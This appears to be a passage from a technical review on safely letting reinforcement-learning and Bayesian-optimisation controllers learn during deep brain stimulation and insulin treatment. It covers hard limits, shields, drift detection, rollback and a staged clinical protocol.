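No larger trial or home trial of the Duke policies appears to have been published. Dennis Turner, the neurosurgeon on the Duke team, co-authored a study of adaptive stimulation at home, which *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2024) cites. That study used proportional control, a conventional method that adjusts the treatment in proportion to a measured signal.

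*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) still lists the amount of training data and the limits of implanted processors among the main problems with RL for DBS. Gupta and colleagues consider deep networks too demanding for implants. Their bandit method needs neither a deep network nor training beforehand, but it has so far been tested only in simulation.

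Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, have also used patients' recordings, but to choose stimulation settings rather than to learn a policy. Dolan (2025) describes the work in *Machine learning helps tailor deep brain stimulation to improve gait*. The researchers used wearable sensors and implanted electrodes to record how different settings affected each person's walking. They then used machine learning to find better settings for each person, and walking improved significantly. A fixed setting is easier for a clinician to check than a neural network, but it can't respond to changes in the patient's condition during the day.

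An implant in another study from the same university adjusts stimulation much faster than the Duke system could. *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson's Patients' Every Step* (Krigel, 2026) reports that the implant detects brain signals linked to each step and responds within a fraction of a second, which helped improve gait and reduce falls. A controller that acts every two seconds would miss most individual steps, however well it was trained.

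In 2023, the Duke group could treat constant stimulation as the only approved option, but Medtronic's adaptive system, which follows fixed rules, has since been approved. Exploratory results from the system's main trial, reported by Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), suggested that its slower mode gave patients more time with good movement and no troublesome dyskinesia than constant stimulation did. A learned policy now has to improve on this simpler device, such as by controlling symptoms better or requiring fewer programming visits.

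## Learning while treatment is running

The Duke policies changed only between visits, so clinicians could test each new version before it controlled any stimulation. They could not do this with a policy that updates during treatment. Such a policy may suit the patient sooner, but every action it tries in order to learn is applied to the patient.

### What changes when the policy can change

When a controller explores during treatment, the patient receives the settings it tries, whereas exploring in a simulation uses only computing time. Carter and colleagues' controller makes ten decisions a second, so if it explored in 5% of them after deployment, it would deliver 43,200 experimental settings a day. Most would last a tenth of a second, but any of them could come at a dangerous moment, such as when the patient is walking downstairs.

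Even careful adjustment can cause side effects. In the main trial of Medtronic's adaptive device, clinicians chose the settings and the device followed a fixed rule, but HMP Global Learning Network reports 60 stimulation-related adverse events during setup and adjustment. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia.

Harm can also appear late. Insulin given at dinner can cause low glucose at midnight, and a family may need days to notice that DBS has changed a patient's mood. By then the DBS controller has made many thousands of other decisions and may have revised its policy several times, so it is hard to tell which version caused the harm.

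An update can also make earlier test results unreliable, because they apply only to the tested policy. In a neural network, the same adjustable numbers determine the response to many different readings, so an update that improves treatment in the afternoon can also change treatment at night, which nobody has tested with the new version.

*Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) presents a controller designed around the conflict between treating and exploring. A fast inner loop times the stimulation to the beta rhythm, while a slow outer loop tries new settings for the inner one. The experiments used only a simulated brain, but separating the loops is useful for patients too, because a clinician could freeze the outer loop while treatment continues.

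### Limits that the learner cannot change

The simplest safeguard is a separate piece of software or hardware between the learner and the patient. If the learner proposes an amplitude $\tilde a_t$, the device delivers the closest value $a_t$ that satisfies

$$L \le a_t \le U, \qquad |a_t - a_{t-1}| \le r$$

$L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest permitted amplitudes, and $r$ is the largest permitted change in one step. These limits hold whatever the learner does, because they don't depend on any prediction. They assume that the hardware delivers the amplitude the software sets, and that all settings in the range are safe in any order and for any length of time.

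That last assumption often fails for drugs. Moore and colleagues' propofol controller could give at most 5 milligrams per decision, but it made a decision every five seconds, so it could give up to 3,600 milligrams an hour. A drug controller therefore also needs a limit on the total dose. For DBS, the rate limit should usually allow faster reductions than increases, so that the device can withdraw a harmful setting quickly.

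The learner must not be able to change its own limits. In *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*, Serafini, Rosales and Garelli added reinforcement learning to an insulin controller that had already been through clinical trials in Argentina. Once per simulated week, the learned policy raised or lowered the controller's cap on the insulin still active in the body, by up to 10%. In eight of ten virtual adults, it eliminated low glucose, which a simple hand-written rule for changing the cap had not done. But in one of the other two, time with low glucose was 9.3%, compared with 1.5% under the simple rule.

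The cap is there to prevent low glucose, so a policy that can raise it can also weaken the patient's protection. Small steps don't prevent this, because 16 increases of 10% in a row would multiply the cap by 4.6 if they compound. It would be safer to let the learner move the cap only within a range set by a clinician.

### Constrained RL protects an average

Constrained RL puts safety into the learning problem itself. The learner looks for

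$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $C$ is the expected total of some cost, such as time with low glucose, and $d$ is the permitted amount. Many algorithms do this by maximising $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$ and raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ whenever the cost is above $d$. In a patient, that would mean the penalty rises only after the harm has begun.

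At best, the finished policy meets the limit on average in the system it trained on. Among 100 patients, an average of 1% of time with low glucose could mean that 99 have none and one has low glucose continuously.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how well such limits carry over to new patients. They trained eight constrained algorithms on one virtual patient from each age group and type of diabetes, then tested the policies on nine others. Seven of the algorithms met both safety goals in the training patients, with glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a risk score below 5. All seven missed both goals in the new patients, where time in range fell to 74–78%. The eighth algorithm did badly in both sets of patients.

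### A filter that replaces unsafe actions

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, often called a shield, which checks the policy's proposed doses without changing the policy itself. For each likely dose, a learned model forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The filter steers the policy away from doses whose forecast drops below 80 milligrams per decilitre. Low glucose begins at 70, and the margin of 10 allows for forecasting errors.

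Suppose the forecast is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$. If the filter permits only doses whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$, Kwon and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{glucose stays at or above } 70) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This limit applies to a single decision. With $\alpha$ at 5% and a decision every five minutes, it would allow an average of 14 failures a day, although many of them would overlap. The forecast must also be equally reliable for the doses that pass the filter, but a filter that picks doses that look safe will tend to pick those for which the glucose forecast is too high.

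The filter that Kwon and colleagues tested is also looser than the one in the theorem. It makes dangerous doses less likely instead of forbidding them. It also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because noise in that range made it overreact, so the forecasts give no protection as glucose becomes low. Below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate.

The filter still helped most of the policies. In virtual patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised one algorithm's time in range from 79% to 93%. In virtual patients without a pump, it raised the same algorithm's time in range by only about 4 percentage points, and their glucose became more variable. The forecasting model was trained on the same simulator used in the tests, so its errors would probably be larger in real people. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could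 make the forecasts wrong.

A filter built from fixed rules often made glucose control worse than no filter. Its large insulin corrections lowered glucose too far, and it then recommended food, which raised glucose again. A filter that changes doses is part of the feedback loop, so developers have to test its stability along with the policy's.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good setting in few trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every untried setting $x$. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

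The safe version starts from settings known to be tolerable and permits a new one only if a cautious estimate of its side effects is below a limit:

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) < \text{limit}$$

An early algorithm of this kind treated safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) instead measures safety separately from performance. This is necessary for deep brain stimulation (DBS) because a setting can stop a patient's tremor and still slur their speech.

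The following numbers are illustrative. Patients rate side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), the limit is 3, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Setting | Predicted side effect | Standard deviation | Upper estimate | May the program try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | Yes |
| B | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | No |

If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, setting A has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of exceeding the limit, and setting B has about a 1 in 9 chance. The program could still try B later if results from nearby settings lower the upper estimate for B.

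Suppose the model is wrong. In the model, side effects grow smoothly with amplitude, but in the patient, the current at setting A reaches a neighbouring nerve pathway and causes a severe side effect, with a true score of 3.4. The probability of a score that high, correctly calculated from the model, was less than one in 600,000.

A delayed side effect causes a different failure. Suppose the patient tries setting A for 30 seconds and reports a side-effect score of 1, but the score would reach 3.5 after an hour. The program records the 1 and lowers its predictions for similar settings. Its estimate for setting B, which is stronger, might drop to 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, giving an upper estimate of 2.4. The program may then try B because it treated the low early score as evidence of safety.

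When a setting's upper estimate is exactly at the limit, a trial at that setting has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. Over 18 independent trials like this, the chance of at least one violation is 34%, so a guarantee has to cover the whole search.

### What the guarantee needs in practice

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain why this is hard to achieve. The theory gives values of $\beta$ that cover every setting and every trial, but as far as they know, all earlier implementations of the leading family of algorithms used a rule of thumb instead, usually $\beta = 2$. That loses the theoretical guarantee, and in their numerical experiments the true function sometimes fell well outside the supposed bounds.

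Using the proper $\beta$ is also difficult because calculating it requires an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, roughly a measure of how large and uneven the function can be. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Setting it too low leads to unsafe trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that a very high limit can leave the search stuck at its starting point. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a way to estimate the limit from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The guarantee still holds only with high probability and under the paper's assumptions about the function.

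Fiedler and colleagues prefer an assumption that engineers can check more easily, a maximum slope $l$. If a patient gave setting $x_i$ a score of $y_i$, and ratings are never wrong by more than $E$, the true side effect $g$ at another setting satisfies

$$g(x) \le y_i + E + l\,|x - x_i|$$

Suppose a patient rates side effects at 2.0 volts as 1, ratings are accurate to within 0.5, and side effects never rise by more than 2 points per volt. The program may then try 2.6 volts, where side effects can be at most 2.7, but not 2.8 volts, where they could reach 3.1. A clinician can at least debate whether 2 points per volt is realistic. But this bound also fails if side effects start abruptly or appear after the patient has given the rating.

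### Automated DBS programming in patients

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes using safe Bayesian optimisation to choose spinal cord stimulation that helps people with tetraplegia grip. A bad setting can be painful. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, which is far more than most people could sit through in one visit.

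A group at Emory University needed far fewer trials for DBS. *Precision Neuromodulation Therapies Using Artificial Intelligence* (Sarikhani, 2023) describes tests in 15 people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. All had lived with an implant for at least six months and already had settings chosen by a clinician. The program varied the amplitude and the electrode contacts but not the frequency or pulse width.

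For each setting, the program changed the stimulation, waited ten seconds and then asked for two movements of ten seconds each. A smartwatch scored the tremor from 0 to 4, and the patient rated side effects from 0 to 3. The program then minimised

$$J = (\text{tremor with stimulation} - \text{tremor without}) + \text{side-effect penalty}$$

The penalty was 0 for no side effect, 1 for a mild one, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A moderate side effect therefore cancelled out even the largest possible reduction in tremor.

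In phase one, a clinician set a maximum amplitude for each contact. In phase two, the program found its own limits by safe Bayesian optimisation, starting at 1 volt on each contact. It predicted a side-effect score separately for each contact and excluded settings whose score might reach 3. That rule would have allowed moderate side effects, so Sarikhani added fixed limits. While testing single contacts, the program could extend the range by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt nothing and 0.5 volts after a mild side effect. After a moderate or severe one, it could not go higher on that contact. The program could never exceed 5 volts, and staff could shut off the stimulation at once.

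The tremor scores below are averages of the individual results, on an examination with a maximum of 28 to 32 points. Two people took part in both phases.

| | Clinician set the limits | Program found the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 7 |
| Tremor without stimulation | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| Tremor with the clinician's setting | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Tremor with the program's setting | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Settings tried, single contacts only | 15.1 | 17.7 |
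| Settings tried in total | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| Preferred program / no preference / clinician | 2 / 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 1 |

The program's settings controlled tremor about as well as the clinicians'. The trial was too small to show that they are equally good, and both the patients and the examiner knew which setting was on during this examination. Four of the 15 patients had more tremor with the program's setting than with the clinician's. For two of them, Sarikhani thinks this was probably because handwriting and drawing, which the program had not tested, brought out their tremor.

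Sarikhani compares the 15 to 18 settings with the 25 needed by an earlier program that searched a fixed grid, and the review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* gives the same 15 to 18 range. That range leaves out a further search of contact combinations, which ten of the 17 sessions needed. The full search averaged 21 settings in phase one and 30 in phase two.

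The fixed limits probably account for much of the safety. Sarikhani added the step limits to compensate for using the model's confidence bounds directly, a common shortcut that expands the permitted range more aggressively. Each trial lasted about half a minute, so the program could not learn about side effects that take longer to appear.

Other groups have kept a clinician more closely involved. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) used Bayesian optimisation to reduce rigidity. *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients* (Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that combines sensor readings with a clinician's ratings of several symptoms and keeps suggesting settings until it converges.

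All of these programs search for one good setting and then stop. The trials show that a program can explore in a patient under supervision, but a policy that kept learning at home would have to explore without the staff who made these trials safe.

### Two minutes with a bandit

Gupta and colleagues propose T3P, a bandit algorithm for the implant itself. It skips pretraining and has run only on a computational brain model. It first tries 31 combinations of frequency and amplitude for one second each, then drops the six with the lowest rewards. It usually chooses the best so far from the other 25, but at first it picks one at random 20% of the time. This share falls by 2.5 percentage points a round, reaching zero after eight rounds.

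On two small processors, the search took between 43 and 94 seconds, depending on the processor's speed. Each time works out to 39 rounds, made up of the 31 initial trials and the eight rounds with random choices. The search therefore followed a fixed schedule, and its duration does not show how quickly the evidence became convincing. It nearly always ended on the setting that Gupta and colleagues had found best on average, but a real brain would give noisier readings.

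Those two minutes could be unpleasant for a patient. Of the 31 initial settings, 18 are above the amplitude that Gupta and colleagues treat as typical, including six at twice that amplitude. The algorithm has to try every setting once before it can drop any, and it has no rule against settings that might cause pain or a muscle spasm. The reward includes beta power and energy use but not side effects.

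One second is also too short to judge most effects. At the Emory pace of 30 seconds per setting, 39 rounds would take almost 20 minutes and would still miss slow side effects. Symptoms left over from one setting could also affect the result for the next.

T3P repeats the search when a timer runs out or beta power changes noticeably. With an hourly timer, a patient would spend between 17 and 37 minutes a day in the search. Busch and colleagues found that involuntary movements can look like high beta power, so they might trigger a new search that gives a series of stronger settings to a patient who already has too much stimulation.

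Gupta and colleagues consider a search of less than two minutes clinically acceptable. That may be true for a patient sitting in a clinic if the search tries only settings that patient has already tolerated. It is much less likely to be true for someone driving or climbing stairs. A home version could start the search only after the patient sits down and agrees to it.

T3P makes it easy to reject a setting. Making a neural network avoid a particular output is harder. In one simulated test, the user objected to the chosen setting at round 75, and the algorithm removed it from the list and settled on the next best by round 111. But rejecting a setting removes only that one, and a similar setting might cause the same discomfort.

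### Checking updates and reversing them

A developer can test an updated policy in parallel before using it. The current policy continues to treat the patient while the new one receives the same measurements and records the doses it would have given. This can show that the new policy runs reliably, stays within its limits and doesn't make sudden large changes, but not how the patient would have responded to its doses.

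Small updates make surprises less likely, as long as the developer also limits the total change. Twenty successive increases of 2% raise a dose by 49%. The developer should therefore compare each new version with both the version just before it and the last policy that passed full testing.

Drift detection looks for signs that the patient or the equipment has changed. One method adds up the errors in the controller's predictions. If $e_t$ is the latest error, measured in standard deviations, the running total is

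$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 0.5)$$

and the device raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 5. When the predictions are sound, the errors average zero and the total usually stays low. If the errors shift upwards by one standard deviation, the total grows by an average of 0.5 per reading and triggers the alarm after about ten readings. With one reading a day, that means ten days of unsuitable treatment. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The method also detects only changes that affect the measured signal, so a DBS controller that predicts beta power could miss a change in mood completely.

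T3P responds to a change by exploring again. Stopping learning first would be safer, because the change could come from a damaged lead or a movement artefact. The device could then switch to its fallback controller, such as the patient's previous constant setting. This protects the patient only if the fallback still suits them and the device switches in time.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the policy. If the device stores exact copies, rollback is guaranteed to restore the old software, but it can't remove insulin already in the body or undo a fall. The previous version may also be the wrong one to restore, because a harm that appears after three weeks could have begun several updates ago. The device should therefore keep the last fully tested version and a record of which version was running at each time.

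Stopping rules limit how long a search can last. The Emory program stopped testing single contacts after five consecutive settings without a meaningful improvement, or after 30 settings at most. A trial also needs rules for harm, such as ending all exploration after one severe side effect. Rules for harm can prevent further exposure only after someone has noticed the harm and linked it to the treatment.

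Patient and clinician overrides have the same weakness, because a stop button works only if someone notices the problem and can reach the button.

### Whether any simulation-trained policy has kept learning in a patient

No published trial appears to have shown RL continuing to update a simulation-trained policy while it treated a patient. Carter and colleagues hope to do this but have not tried it. The Duke policies learned from patients, but only between visits, and were not first trained on a simulated brain.

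Insulin advisers come closest to controllers that are trained in simulation and keep learning while they treat real patients. *Advanced decision support system for individuals with diabetes on multiple daily injections* (2024) presents simulated and clinical results for an algorithm that uses Q-learning to follow changes in a person's insulin needs. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, by Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, reports a proof-of-concept trial in people with type 1 diabetes. Both aim to personalise doses, which may involve learning during treatment, but it is unclear from their published summaries whether either started from a policy trained in simulation. Panagiotou, Olsen and colleagues tested another personalised adviser only on simulated patients in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

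The trial in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* treated 16 real patients using a policy trained on a patient model. The researchers had first tested the policy in simulation, compared its doses with physicians' doses, and run a blinded review. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre, and no patient had severe low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, so other parts of the patients' care may have contributed to the fall. It is a useful example of testing in stages, but it is not evidence that a policy can safely keep learning during treatment.

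### A protocol in stages

A cautious developer could introduce continued learning for DBS in stages. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real trial would have to justify its own. Fixed amplitude and rate limits, a stop button and an automatic fallback stay active in every stage that involves a patient.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy learns in virtual patients from a model it has not trained on. The developer adds delayed side effects, drift and sensor faults. | No setting breaks a fixed limit, and the monitors catch every added fault. |
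| Frozen policy in the clinic | A fixed policy treats patients within amplitudes they have already tolerated. | Symptoms are no worse than with usual treatment, within a margin set in advance. |
| Learning in the background | The frozen policy treats the patient while the learner proposes updates that nobody uses. | For a month, every proposal stays within the limits and close to the tested policy. |
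| Supervised exploration | Staff try new settings one at a time and wait for slow side effects before the next. | Side effects stay below the predicted upper estimate in 59 out of 59 trials. |
| One update | Patients use the old and new policies in random order, without knowing which is on. | The new policy is no worse within the agreed margin, and staff can restore the old one. |
| Approved updates at home | A clinician approves at most one update a month. | Six months pass without a serious side effect linked to an update. |
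| Automatic updates at home | The device accepts small updates within the tested range. | Learning continues only while no alarm is active and total change stays below its cap. |

The number 59 comes from the same calculation as the limits on risk in small trials. If the upper estimate failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. This assumes that the trials are independent, so they should be spread across many patients. The calculation also covers only side effects that appear while staff are still watching.

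A serious side effect at any stage should stop the learning and return the patient to the last fully tested treatment. Learning should resume only after the team has found and corrected the cause and repeated every stage that the correction could affect.
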